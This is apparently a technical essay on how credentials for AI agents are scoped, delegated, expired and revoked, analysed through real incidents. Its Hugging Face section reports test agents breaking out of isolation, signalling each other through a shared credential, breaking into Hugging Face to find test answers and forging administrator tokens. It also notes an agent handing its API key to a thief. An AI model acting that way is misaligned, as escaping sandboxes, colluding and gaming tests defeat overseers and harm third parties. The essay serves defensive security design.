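Businesses use Drift, an AI chatbot from the sales-software company Salesloft, to talk to website visitors, and connect it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. In a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the company said attackers had access to its GitHub account between March and June 2025. The attackers then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other software.

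The attackers used these tokens from about 8 to 18 August, according to Google's account of the thefts, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems, then searched it for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for the data platform Snowflake. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The stolen credentials included refresh tokens, so the expiry of an access token would not have shut the attackers out.

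Cloudflare (2025) published a timeline of the theft from its Salesforce system. The attackers logged in on 12 August and spent several days studying how the company organised its data. On 17 August they exported the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Salesloft cut off the stolen tokens on 20 August, and Cloudflare learned of the theft three days later. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text, where customers had pasted them while asking for help. It replaced them all and found no sign that anyone had misused them.

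The attackers also stole tokens for Drift's e-mail connection and used them to read mail in a few Google accounts. These tokens worked only for accounts connected to Drift, so the attackers couldn't read the mail of other people at the same companies. The Salesforce tokens were much less restricted, at least at Cloudflare, where one token was enough to copy every support case.

The identity company Okta also used Drift. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025), the attackers tried a stolen token on Okta's Salesforce system but failed because Okta allowed connections only from a list of network addresses. Okta sells security products and is describing its own success, but it credits a Salesforce feature. CyberScoop reports that many companies don't restrict addresses this way because the work is manual and needs help from every supplier. In October 2025, thieves used tokens stolen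 from another Salesforce add-on, Gainsight. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) notes that both suppliers had already made their address ranges available, so customers could have set up the restriction before either theft.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They were looking for answers to their test tasks.

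According to OpenAI's technical report, many test runs shared one credential for an internal service that supplied software packages. Agents misused it to leave messages for one another, which required no security flaw. In June, they used it with a flaw to gain administrator access. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs in early July and resumed testing.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed on the internet and shared them with other agents. The agents used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to reach its production systems. By 12 July they had collected credentials for its databases, messaging, code and cloud services, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The next day they obtained the signing key of OpenAI's package service and used it to forge administrator credentials.

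Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident at OpenAI's offices for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were involved, each in a separate sandbox, or isolated computing environment.

### Limiting a token to one service, job and run

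Audience restriction works only if every service checks the audience field and rejects a token that has no audience instead of assuming it is valid everywhere.

The field can name more than one service, which is risky. Suppose J-17's token is a bearer token that works at both the deployment service and the test system. When the agent runs a test, it gives the test system a token that can also publish to production. Anyone who has broken into the test system can copy the token and use it to publish. If the agent has a separate token for each service, a token copied from the test system works only there. The agent has to make one more request to the issuer, which is a small burden for a ten-minute job.

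An audience check can't distinguish between two products behind the same service, so the issuer can also limit a token to one resource within that service. Drift's e-mail tokens, for example, were limited to certain accounts. J-17's token might cover only `web/production`.

A job identifier is meant to separate jobs that use the same service, but it doesn't specify which resources a job may use. When the deployment service receives a token marked J-17 with a request to publish the company's mobile app, it needs a list of J-17's approved resources, either from a central register or in the token itself, where the issuer can put it. Every service that accepts the token has to check each request against that list. If the deployment service does this but the log archive doesn't, the agent can still use J-17's token to read another job's logs.

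A separate identity for each agent run prevents one run from using another's token. The issuer creates a key pair for the run, or accepts one that the run creates, and ties the run's tokens to that key. If 50 agents run at once, the company can cut off one without stopping the others, and can tell from its logs which run made each request. OpenAI's shared credential alone couldn't identify which agent had left a message.

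But agents with separate identities can still cooperate. An agent that can read its own private key can send it to another agent along with the token. The company can prevent this by keeping the key in the software around the model, as Silverlock proposes, so that the agent can't read it. Even then, the agent can make requests for other agents. Those requests have genuine signatures, so the company also has to limit what each run may do.

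### Passing authority to another agent

A job may involve several agents, each needing only part of the authority. Coetzee's SPT-Txn allows an agent to delegate authority but not to widen it. Every hand-over has to follow these rules:

- Scope: the new token, called the child, must fit within the scope of the token above it, its parent. A number in the parent is a maximum, a list can only lose entries, and a single text value must stay the same.
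- Omitted limits: if the child leaves out a limit, it inherits that limit from the nearest token above it that has one.
- Time: the child must not expire after its parent, and the issuer must refuse an explicit request for a later time.
- Depth: the root token sets how many further hand-overs are allowed. The number falls by exactly one each time, and at zero the agent can't delegate again.

The enforcement point applies the intersection of all the scopes in the chain, meaning only what every token permits:

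effective scope = scope₁ ∩ scope₂ ∩ … ∩ scopeₙ

Suppose after release 2.4 goes out, the coding agent asks a test agent to check the live site. The test agent passes part of the work to a helper that measures how the site performs under heavy traffic. The company wants to limit this traffic because too much would slow the site for customers. The helper requests its token without stating a traffic limit.

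| Limit | Coding agent (root token) | Test agent | Helper | What the helper may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Publish, test | Test | Test | Test |
| Targets | Production, beta | Production | Production | Production |
| Requests per second | At most 50 | At most 20 | Not stated | At most 20 |
| Expiry | 10:10 | 10:08 | 10:08 | Until 10:08 |
| Further hand-overs | 2 | 1 | 0 | None |

The helper now asks to send 40 requests a second to the production site. The enforcement point checks the whole chain of tokens, finds the limit of 20 in the test agent's token, and refuses. It would have accepted the request if it had checked only the helper's token, which has no traffic limit, or if it had also checked the root token, which allows up to 50, but skipped the test agent's token in the middle. The issuer would have refused if the helper had asked for a token that lasted until 10:12 or tried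 to pass the work to a fourth agent.

Coetzee ranks errors in these rules as the second most likely risk in SPT-Txn, after mismatched intent digests. Such errors include checking a child token on its own and letting a child add permissions with an entry such as "also allow staging". Coetzee therefore wants developers to generate large numbers of random chains and check that authority never increases in any of them.

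Narrowing limits each chain separately, but not the total across several chains. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) proposes a similar scheme, using a trip to Paris as an example. The user gives a coordinating agent a budget of $5,000, and the coordinator gives $1,500 of it to a flight agent. Three other agents arrange hotels, restaurants and local transport. If the coordinator gave each of the four agents $1,500, every token would be narrower than its parent, but the agents could spend $6,000 in total. To prevent this, the agents need a shared record of spending, such as CapLease's ledger.

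The narrowing rules also can't correct a root token that is broader than the job. In the example, the root token includes beta, although Ana and Ben approved only production. The coding agent could therefore give a helper a token for beta without breaking any of the rules.

### Tokens for one pair of agents

Helpers also need protection from agents that shouldn't be contacting them. Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *SAGA*, describe a system in which each token works only between two particular agents. Users register their agents with a central service, the Provider, and set a contact policy for each one. The policy lists who may contact the agent and how many one-time keys each may obtain. To contact a test agent, the coding agent would follow these steps:

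1. It asks the Provider for permission. If the test agent's policy allows contact, the Provider returns one of that agent's one-time public keys and reduces the coding agent's allowance by one.
2. The two agents connect and check each other's certificates.
3. Each agent combines its own private key with the other's public key, which gives both the same secret.
4. The test agent creates a token with an expiry time, a maximum number of requests and the coding agent's public key. It encrypts the token with the shared secret.
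5. The coding agent attaches the token to each request. The test agent checks that it belongs to the coding agent, has not expired and has requests left.

The agents contact the Provider again only when they need a new token. If *Q* is the number of requests per token, the extra time for *m* requests is

extra time = (round trip to the Provider + cryptographic work) × ⌈m / Q⌉

The brackets mean that the result is rounded up. To make 100 requests, an agent contacts the Provider ten times if each token covers ten requests, or 100 times if each covers one. A higher limit saves time but lets a compromised agent do more before it needs another key. The allowance also limits the total number of requests. If a policy gives an agent 15 keys and each token covers ten requests, the agent can make at most 150 requests before the user has to allow more.

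Syros and colleagues tested their implementation against eight kinds of attack. It blocked seven, including connections without valid certificates, expired tokens, tokens issued to another agent and contact that the policy forbade. In the eighth, a malicious agent had a valid token and could use it until it expired or ran out of requests. The tests show that the code follows the protocol, but the protocol's rules already determined the results, and the same researchers wrote both the attacks and the defence.

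SAGA added 0.165 seconds to each of three tasks when the two agents and the Provider were on three different continents and each token covered ten requests. The fastest task, an expense report, took about 28 seconds, mostly because of the language model, and the delay was just under 0.6% of that. All the agents completed their tasks.

SAGA describes its tokens as scoped to a task, but the token has no field that identifies the task. The agents are supposed to discard the token when they finish. If they don't, the coding agent can keep using J-17's token to ask the test agent for help with another job until the token expires or runs out of requests. SAGA also doesn't check the content of requests, so a permitted agent can still pass on a planted instruction. If an agent copies itself or shares its keys with another agent, the copy or the other agent can use its tokens too. They share the same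 limits on time and requests, but the agent receiving their requests can't tell them apart.

### Which controls would have mattered

Apart from Okta's address restriction, nobody has tested these controls against either incident. The table is therefore an analysis based on the published accounts, not a finding by the investigators.

| Control | Salesloft Drift | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Key-bound tokens | Stopped it, if the attackers couldn't use Drift's keys | Stopped use of the exposed user credentials, if their keys weren't exposed too |
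| Restricted network addresses | Stopped it at Okta | Stopped use of those credentials, if their owners had fixed addresses |
| Resource or job limits checked by the service | Stopped the export of support cases, if the chatbot didn't need them | Reduced what each credential could open |
| Short lifetime without a refresh token | Shortened it | Shortened the use of each credential |
| Limit on the number of requests | Little effect | Slowed the agents |
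| Separate identity for each run | No effect | Made individual agents easier to trace and cut off |
| Audience restriction | No effect | No effect |
| Narrowing rules for delegation | No effect | No effect |

Audience restriction fails in both cases because the attackers and the agents used most of the credentials at services that had issued them or already accepted them. Salesforce, for example, was the right audience for Drift's Salesforce tokens. No one delegated authority in a way that the narrowing rules could have caught, either.

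Key-binding, which Okta recommends, is the strongest candidate for a defense against the Drift thefts, but its value would have depended on where Salesloft kept the private keys. The attackers were inside Drift's AWS environment, so they could have taken both the keys and the tokens if the two had been stored together. Keeping the keys in a hardware module would have forced the attackers to stay in that environment to use the tokens, which would have given Salesloft more chance to notice them.

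Narrower permissions would have helped even if the attackers had the keys. A chatbot that collects visitors' contact details doesn't need to export every support case. But neither Google nor Cloudflare lists the permissions that the tokens had, so it isn't clear how far customers could have reduced them without breaking Drift. A limit on requests would have done little, because Salesforce's bulk export can copy a whole set of records in one operation. A ten-minute token would have given the attackers less time, but still enough for the export from Cloudflare, which took less than four minutes.

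No control on OpenAI's own tokens would have been enough to contain the agents at Hugging Face, because they went outside their jobs by using other people's credentials. Hugging Face also had no record of OpenAI's jobs to check requests against. Separate identities would have replaced the shared credential, but they wouldn't have fixed the flaws that gave agents administrator access. The agents also rebuilt their message board in July with requests that required no credential. Once they had the package service's signing key, they could create valid administrator tokens for that service, so limits written into its tokens no longer restricted them.

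Key-binding would have made the 14 exposed credentials useless without their private keys. That might have stopped the intrusion at that point, but the agents searched so persistently that they could plausibly have found another way in.

### Secrets that an agent is allowed to read

Even when a job token is perfectly enforced, an agent can get around its limits by using another credential it finds while working. Suppose J-17 allows the coding agent to read build logs to investigate a failed test, and an engineer once accidentally printed the customer database password in one of them. The agent's request to read that log passes every check. If the agent then uses the password to log in to the database, nothing in the login links it to J-17. The narrowing rules don't apply either, because the password was not derived from the job's token.

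What an agent can reach therefore depends on everything it can read:

reach of a credential = what it permits ∪ reach of every usable credential that it lets the agent read

The sign ∪ means "together with". The definition refers to itself because one secret can lead to another. For example, the database might contain a cloud key that opens a backup with more passwords. The agents at Hugging Face moved from user credentials to production credentials in this way, although they also needed to exploit software flaws.

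Permission to read a store of secrets should be treated as permission to use every secret in it, unless something else prevents their use. It can be hard to know which stores contain secrets. Cloudflare found 104 API tokens in customer support cases, though it doesn't ask customers to put credentials there. It searched for known patterns and random-looking text, a method that can find a typical API key but may miss a password made of ordinary words.

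The wallet that Subramanian and Sengupta propose keeps an agent's own keys in a separate program, where the language model can't read them. This protects J-17's key but not a database password in a log. A broker can protect the password as well if the company moves it into the broker and removes every other copy. The agent then has to ask the broker to use the password, and the broker can refuse because J-17 doesn't include the database.

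For secrets that nobody has found yet, the company needs controls at the other services. If the database accepts only key-bound credentials, a password in a log isn't enough to gain access. A firewall can also block connections from J-17's agent to the database. Neither measure helps if the agent can send the log to someone outside the company who has another route to the database, so the company also has to control where the agent can send what it reads.

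## Whether expiry can take the place of revocation

J-17's token stops working at 10:10 even if nobody has noticed a problem, whereas a database password in an old log works until somebody changes it. Some engineers conclude that a company with such short-lived tokens doesn't need to revoke them. Avirneni (2025) takes this position for build pipelines in *Intent-Aware Authorization for Zero Trust CI/CD*. In that design, a broker gives each job a 15-minute credential. If somebody withdraws the approval, the broker doesn't revoke the current credential, but it won't issue another.

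Refusing to renew a short-lived credential has practical advantages over revoking it. A service that checks a signed token by itself accepts it until it expires, so cancelling a token early requires some way to tell every service. Certificates have revocation lists, but Avirneni considers them too complex to operate for jobs that last minutes. Refusing the next credential requires a change only at the broker. Access also ends if the broker crashes, because it issues no new credentials and the existing ones expire.

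The opposing view is that a credential lasting minutes lasts too long when the action can't be undone, and that even immediate revocation can leave earlier requests running. Suppose the broker gives the J-17 agent a 15-minute credential at 10:00 and Ben withdraws his approval at 10:03. The broker will refuse to issue another credential when this one expires at 10:15, but until then the agent can still publish release 2.4, which takes seconds.

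Avirneni's sample policy has a similar gap. It lets a pipeline publish only between 02:00 and 05:00, but the broker checks the time only when it issues the credential. A job that asks for an AWS session at 04:59 could use it until 05:14. AWS sessions last at least 15 minutes, so the broker would have to stop issuing credentials at 04:45 to keep to the rule. The paper lists "fine-grained revocation of active credentials" among the benefits of its approach, but the mechanism it describes doesn't affect active credentials.

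### How much a shorter lifetime helps

A simple model gives a sense of what expiry can do against theft. Let T be the token's lifetime and D the time that a thief needs between copying the token and using it. If the theft is equally likely at any moment in the token's life, the time left on the token is equally likely to be anything from zero to T. The thief succeeds if more than D is left, so

chance that the stolen token still works = 1 − D/T (zero if D is greater than T)

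The average time for which the thief can use the token, counting a failed theft as zero, is

average usable time = (T − D)² / 2T (zero if D is greater than T)

The table compares a thief who needs five minutes with one who needs 30 seconds.

| Lifetime | Chance of success, D = 5 minutes | Average usable time, D = 5 minutes | Chance of success, D = 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 92% | 25 minutes | 99% |
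| 15 minutes | 67% | 3.3 minutes | 97% |
| 10 minutes | 50% | 1.3 minutes | 95% |
| 5 minutes | 0% | 0 | 90% |
| 1 minute | 0% | 0 | 50% |

Cutting the lifetime from an hour to ten minutes reduces the slower thief's chance of success by less than half, but reduces the average usable time by 95%. Short lifetimes are therefore much better at stopping a long theft, such as copying a large archive, than at preventing one quick action. In J-17 the chance of success matters more, because a thief needs only one request to publish something to production.

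The 0% in the five-minute row also depends on services enforcing expiry exactly. If they accept tokens for three minutes after expiry to allow for clocks that disagree, the slower thief needs a token with only two minutes left before expiry. The chance of success then rises from 0% to 60% for a five-minute token and from 50% to 80% for a ten-minute one. Many companies can't choose five minutes anyway, because AWS sessions last at least 15 minutes and Kubernetes tokens at least ten. At those minimums, the slower thief has a 67% chance with AWS and a 50% chance with Kubernetes, even without leeway.

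In the model, theft is equally likely throughout the token's life, which isn't always true. An attacker who watches a log as the agent writes to it may see the token with almost its whole lifetime left. Someone who finds last month's log gets only expired tokens. An attacker who keeps access to the agent's machine can copy each new token as it arrives, so expiry makes little difference.

A misled agent already holds the token, so D is zero and the chance of success is 100% for any lifetime.

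### How quickly attackers use what they find

Recent attacks suggest that D can be short. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for application secrets. An application uses such a secret to identify itself to an issuer and obtain tokens. The attackers used ARTEX, an open-source tool in which AI agents plan and carry out attacks on computer systems. Its author published it for authorised security testing.

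Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) reports that, in one case from that investigation, an agent found a leaked secret, signed in to Microsoft's identity service and began taking data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's cloud store for secrets, five minutes after it started searching. Some of its requests failed because they used the wrong version of the interface, but it had corrected them about 28 seconds later. The article is a sponsored piece by an employee of GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets. It presents the case as part of a campaign built on ARTEX, while Cybersecurity360's *Artex* notes that Microsoft attributes the case to agentic software in general.

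The five-minute figure is a single observation, not an average, as Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) points out. It also overstates D. The clock started when the agent began its search, so the time from finding the secret to using it must have been shorter than five minutes. Expiry therefore protects less in this case than the five-minute column suggests.

But the agent found an application secret, which works for much longer than a ten-minute token. The news report *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (Jones, 2026) says that from 28 October researchers saw one network address sign in to several organisations with stolen credentials that were still valid. Shorter-lived access tokens would have achieved little, because the attackers could use the secret to get more. If the developers had leaked only a ten-minute token,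 it would probably have expired before any search found it. The case therefore supports getting rid of long-lived secrets more strongly than it supports shortening tokens from ten minutes to five.

Deleting a secret from a repository doesn't revoke it. According to Help Net Security, GitGuardian tested a version of ARTEX on a simulated repository with nine planted credentials. The agent began searching within 6 to 13 seconds and found eight of them in every run in which it investigated. One of the eight was an AWS key that had been removed in the commit after it was added. The model then declined to use the credentials, so the test doesn't show how quickly it could have used them.

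Attackers also automate checking stolen credentials. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* describes a server where Google found more than 23,800 secrets and a dashboard that checked and sorted them in real time. An attacker with such a system might need only seconds to test a new token, which would make the 30-second column more realistic. Google also saw an attacker plan, build and run a mass credential theft in less than six hours.

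Other published times measure whole intrusions. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) describes a case in which attackers went from a compromised account to deep access in 15 minutes. Its *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that a group Microsoft links to the Chinese state took less than three hours to get from its first attempts to privileged access. Neither figure can be used as D, because the attackers may have used their first credential within seconds and spent the rest of the time on other steps.

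The three-hour intrusion was also noisy, with more than 151,000 failed sign-in attempts at up to 2,900 a minute. Microsoft says ARTEX doesn't hide its activity by default, and that its bursts of requests and rapid retries stand out in logs. So a company may well notice such an attack within minutes. If it can't revoke the credential, it has to either shut down the service the attackers are using or wait for the credential to expire.

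### A theft that nobody noticed

Revocation depends on somebody noticing that something is wrong. In March 2026 a thief stole an API key for public AI models from METR, the organisation that examined the Hugging Face intrusion, and used it for three weeks (METR 2026). A METR researcher was running agents on a personal cloud machine, behind a login page in an app written largely by AI. A fault in the app silently disabled the login, leaving the machine open to the internet for several days. The thief asked an agent for its API key, and the agent revealed it.

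The thief used about $600,000 worth of model credits, which the developer had given METR for free. METR often runs large evaluations and was used to seeing odd errors about usage limits. Its internal dashboard didn't show everyone the requests that had hit those limits. Since METR wasn't paying for the credits, it didn't get a bill that could have alerted it to the theft, and it had no way to put a spending limit on the key.

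Better revocation would have made no difference during those three weeks, because nobody knew there was anything to revoke. A key that expired after ten minutes would have limited the loss even if nobody noticed the theft. If the thief spent the credits evenly, the theft cost about $20 a minute, so the loss would have been about $200 at most.

Expiry alone might not have shut the thief out, because the thief had also added a login key to the machine to keep access to it. If the agents had been receiving a new API key every ten minutes, the thief could have taken each one until METR found the machine or stopped supplying it with keys. METR has since shortened the lifetimes of its credentials and set up monitoring for unusual use of API keys.

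### Four ways to revoke a token

Someone who wants to cancel J-17's token can start by sending the issuer a standard OAuth revocation request. The issuer marks the token as invalid and, if it has also cancelled the approval, refuses to issue another. But the deployment service will keep accepting the old token until it receives notice of the change. The company can get that notice to services in three ways.

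The service can check the token with the issuer on every use, which gives the most current result but adds to the issuer's work. If 1,000 agents each make ten requests a minute, the issuer has to handle 10,000 checks a minute, compared with issuing only 100 new tokens a minute if each token lasts ten minutes. A service could reduce the load by caching each result for a minute, but it could then accept a revoked token for up to a minute. Even a fresh result can become outdated before the action takes effect, and Santos-Grueiro's reservations are designed to stay valid for a second or so after a withdrawal.

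The issuer can instead publish a signed status list that services download and keep. Each token has a numbered entry, such as 1204 for J-17's token in Coetzee's format, that shows whether the token is still valid. At one bit per token, a list of 120,000 live tokens takes only 15 kilobytes. A service that refreshes its copy every five minutes may accept a revoked token for up to five minutes, plus however long the issuer takes to publish the new list.

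The issuer can also push an event, a signed message about the revocation, to every service that might receive the token. This can take a second or two. A message can get lost or arrive while a service is offline, so the issuer has to keep sending it until each service confirms receipt, and a service that was offline should fetch anything it missed when it comes back. The issuer also needs a complete list of the services, because any service missing from the list will accept the token until it expires.

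Whichever method the company uses, if it revokes one token but leaves the approval in place, the agent can ask for another token and carry on. If it disables the agent's key, it also stops any other job that uses the key. For J-17 the company should cancel the approval, have the issuer refuse new tokens under it, and revoke every live token that came from it, including those held by any helper agents.

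### The exposure that remains

Once somebody decides to revoke, a service can go on accepting the token until it learns of the revocation or the token expires, whichever comes first:

worst-case exposure = the smaller of remaining life and propagation delay

Propagation delay is the time a revocation takes to reach the service. The table applies the formula to J-17's token, which expires at 10:10, and to a one-hour token for the same job.

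| Method | Ten-minute token, cancelled at 10:02 | Ten-minute token, cancelled at 10:08 | One-hour token, cancelled at 10:02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing the next token only | 8 minutes | 2 minutes | 58 minutes |
| Status list, refreshed every 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Pushed event that arrives in 2 seconds | 2 seconds | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Pushed event that gets lost | 8 minutes | 2 minutes | 58 minutes |
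| Asking the issuer on every use | Length of one request | Length of one request | Length of one request |

A status list reduces exposure much less for a short-lived token than for a long-lived one. If cancellations come at random times, a ten-minute token has an average of five minutes left when it is cancelled. A list that services refresh every five minutes reduces that average exposure to about two minutes. For a one-hour token, the same list reduces it from 30 minutes to about two and a half. This partly supports Avirneni's position, because a three-minute reduction may not justify running a list for an agent that only reads files.

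Three minutes may matter a great deal when the agent can publish to customers or move money, but a five-minute revocation list is also too slow for those actions. They require either a pushed revocation event or a check with the issuer on every use.

The formula starts from the decision to revoke. For a theft, the company also has to count the time it takes to notice:

exposure after a theft = the smaller of remaining life and (time to notice + propagation delay)

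At METR, it took three weeks to notice, so a faster revocation message would have made almost no difference. For the group with 151,000 failed sign-ins, the time to notice could have been short, so a delay in delivering the message would have mattered more.

### When the status check is unavailable

Suppose the deployment service can't reach the issuer or refresh its status list. If the service fails closed, it protects customers from an unapproved release, but it also blocks Ana and Ben's approved release until the connection returns, and perhaps an urgent fix for whatever caused the outage. If it fails open, work continues, but an attacker who can cut the connection can prevent revocation. The METR researcher's app had this kind of fault.

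Avirneni would refuse by default when the approval system is down, but would let a company configure a fallback "where appropriate". That fallback is dangerous if it is too broad. If a service normally refreshes its list every minute but accepts a copy up to 30 minutes old during an outage, its worst-case propagation delay is 30 minutes. J-17's token would expire long before that, so the list would offer no guaranteed protection.

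A company can set how old a revocation status can be according to the action. A log archive might accept a status list that is ten minutes old, because the agent only reads from it. A deployment service might require a current status check before it publishes to production. An outage of the status service would then delay the release, but the agent could continue to investigate a failed test.

Shorter token lifetimes make agents more vulnerable to issuer outages. If tokens last for a time T, the issuer is down for a time D, and agents request a new token only when the old one expires, the share of agents that lose access is D/T. A five-minute outage interrupts about 8% of agents with one-hour tokens, half of those with ten-minute tokens and all of those with five-minute tokens. Agents can reduce these interruptions by renewing early. If they renew ten-minute tokens after five minutes, a five-minute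 outage interrupts no agents, but the issuer has to handle twice as many requests.

When an organization suspects an attack but doesn't know which credentials are affected, it may have to cut off all access. In May 2026, after a warning that attackers were targeting it, METR switched off nearly all its public services and its staff's access to sensitive data while it worked out the scope of the attack. It found no sign that the attackers had reached private data. With narrower credentials, an organization could cut off less access at a time.

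### Work that carries on after revocation

Invalidating the token has been enough to stop the agent's work in the cases so far, but it may not be if the deployment service delays publishing. Suppose the service accepts the agent's request at 10:03 and queues it for 10:15, when fewer customers are online. At 10:05 Ana cancels the job, and the company successfully cancels the agent's task, revokes its token and ends its process. At 10:15 a worker program still takes the request from the queue and publishes release 2.4 with the deployment service's own credential.

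Expiry wouldn't have prevented this. The agent's token would have expired at 10:10, five minutes before the release, but the worker doesn't use that token.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, a preprint from September, study this problem. In their example, an agent has placed a message in a queue and made a reservation with an outside provider. Someone then cancels the task, revokes the token and confirms that the process has exited. A remote worker can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a completed action. They set out what each kind of evidence leaves open:

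| What the company observes | What it establishes | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The task system confirms the cancellation | The system accepted or attempted the cancellation | Underlying work, subtasks and messages may still take effect |
| The agent's process has exited | That one process has stopped | Remote tasks, timers and queues may carry on |
| The issuer has revoked the token | The issuer no longer treats that token as valid | Other tokens derived from it, cached permissions and accepted requests may still work |
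| One service reports that it has finished | That service has no open work of its own | A message may be on its way to or from another service |

Cancellation is weak partly by design. Zhu and Wang point out that the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent, which connects agents to one another, both treat cancellation as a request that the other side tries to carry out. A remote service may be past the point where it can stop, so a protocol that guaranteed cancellation would often be wrong. They also cite earlier tests of agent frameworks in which work continued after a cancellation or timeout.

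Stopping everything connected with the job can also stop work that should continue. Suppose the worker that publishes release 2.4 also handles another job, J-18, which has its own approvals. Shutting down the worker would stop J-18 too, but if the company leaves it running, J-17's request may go through.

### Epochs, fences and the final count

Zhu and Wang's answer is root-scoped quiescence. A root is an original grant of authority, such as the approvals for J-17, from which the job's tokens, tasks and messages derive. A root is quiescent when nothing that depends on it can cause a new action and the services have accounted for everything they accepted under it. Other jobs can continue in the meantime.

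Each root has an epoch, a number that can only go up. The tokens and queued requests for J-17 all record its current epoch, which is 1. When Ana cancels the job, the company's software goes through these steps:

1. It moves J-17 from epoch 1 to epoch 2 in a central ledger and, in the same indivisible step, freezes a list of the services involved and of the messages already sent between them. Zhu and Wang call this the cut. From then on, the issuer refuses to create or extend any authority under epoch 1. Moving to epoch 2 doesn't grant any new authority.
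2. It tells every service on the list about the cut. Each service confirms that the cut is genuine and sets up a fence, a permanent local rule that refuses any action relying on epoch 1.
3. Each service searches its queues, timers, reservations and running tasks for work that depends on epoch 1. It ends that work, provides a receipt for anything it accepted before the fence, or moves the work to another valid approval.
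4. Each service signs a report of what it found and which messages it sent and received.
5. A separate program checks the reports against one another and decides whether J-17 is quiescent.

In the example, the worker reaches the queued request at 10:15 and tries to publish. The deployment service refuses because the request carries epoch 1 and the service now has a fence against that epoch. The cut alone wouldn't have prevented publication, because it stops the issuer but not a service that has already accepted the request.

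The fence takes effect some time after the cut. If notice of the cut takes two seconds to reach the deployment service, the service may accept a request under epoch 1 in that time. The system allows for this, but the service must provide a receipt showing that it accepted the request before the fence. The exposure formula therefore still applies to the gap between the cut and the fence.

To stop queued work with a fence, a company also has to make the service check authority again when the work leaves the queue. Zhu and Wang define the commitment point as the last decision about authority that an action needs before it can proceed. If the deployment service makes that decision at 10:15, when the worker takes the request from the queue, the fence stops the release. If it makes the decision at 10:03, when it accepts the request, the release counts as committed before the fence. J-17 could then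 be quiescent by the definition at 10:06, and the release would still go out at 10:15.

Messages in transit need separate treatment. The test system might report that it has nothing left to send, an instant after passing a request to the deployment service. The deployment service might report an empty queue an instant before the request arrives. Both reports would be true, yet the request would still be live. Each message therefore has its own identifier, and the checker compares two sets:

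messages sent before the cut = messages accepted + messages refused at a fence + messages expired

Every message sent under the old epoch must appear exactly once on the right-hand side. If the deployment service accepted a message, it must also report what happened to the resulting work.

After someone withdraws an approval, work can continue only if it has another approval that is sufficient by itself. Suppose the company's policy accepts either Ana and Ben together or the head of engineering alone. If Ben withdraws and the head of engineering has separately approved the release, the service can move the queued request to that approval. It must make the authorization decision again, keep the action exactly the same and issue a single-use receipt. The service can't just relabel the request, since anyone could use that to continue cancelled work. In the same way, the worker can keep running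 J-18 after J-17 is cancelled.

The checker can reach three verdicts. J-17 is quiescent if the evidence is complete and consistent. It is not quiescent if the checker finds live work, such as a message in transit. The verdict is indeterminate if evidence is missing or contradictory and the checker has found no live work. Zhu and Wang never let a timeout change an indeterminate verdict to quiescent, so if one service stays offline, the company may wait indefinitely for confirmation that the job has stopped.

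### Seventeen test cases

Zhu and Wang prove that their checker never wrongly declares a root quiescent, but the proof depends on nine assumptions. The list of services must be complete, every action must pass through a fence, and the services must report accurately and never lose a record in a crash. One forgotten route around a fence would break the guarantee, as it would with a broker or a commit-time check.

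They tested an implementation on 17 scripted cases without an outside provider, and all 17 ended as they had specified. Seven of the cases directly concern queued work. The scheduled action went through in two cases where the system only cancelled the task, and in a third where it made the cut but set up no fence. The service refused the action in two cases with both a cut and a fence, one with a restart and one with an outdated process.

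The case with a cut and no fence is the most useful of these because it separates the fence's contribution from the central ledger's. A separately written checker accepted the records of all 17 cases and rejected all 44 altered records. The researchers had changed the meaning of the altered records and recomputed their hashes so that the files still looked intact.

The test was small, with only seventeen scripted cases. The code followed its rules in those cases, and the results show that a fence can stop work that cancellation misses. The test didn't establish how often real agents leave such work behind, or whether a company could get dozens of outside services to keep the necessary records.

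That last problem may be the hardest. A service that offers no way to query its work, set up a fence, enforce an expiry or return a final receipt can't provide evidence that a job has stopped. If J-17's agent had used such a payment processor, the verdict would remain indeterminate. The token's expiry would still stop new requests to the processor after 10:10, but a payment queued at 10:03 could go out hours later.

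## Whether to fix the policy at approval or apply the policy in force

A policy change can put J-17's authority in doubt even if nobody cancels the job. Suppose the company replaces version 7 of its policy with version 8 at 10:04, while the agent is still working. Ana and Ben haven't withdrawn their approvals, but they gave them under version 7. The deployment service has to judge the agent's next request by version 7, by version 8 or by some combination of the two. A policy hash in the token lets the service detect the change, but the company still has to decide how the service should respond.

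### What the hash has to cover

Hashing only a policy's rules isn't enough, because rules usually refer to data stored elsewhere. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026), a conceptual preprint that reports no measurements, gives a sample policy for an agent that changes prices. The rule allows discounts up to a cap for each product type, but the caps are stored separately. If somebody raised a cap from 10% to 40%, the rule's text and hash would stay the same. Goujon therefore treats the caps as part of the signed policy.

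For J-17, the hash would have to cover at least these items:

| Item | A change that could alter J-17's limits |
|---|---|
| Rules | Somebody removes the requirement for two approvals |
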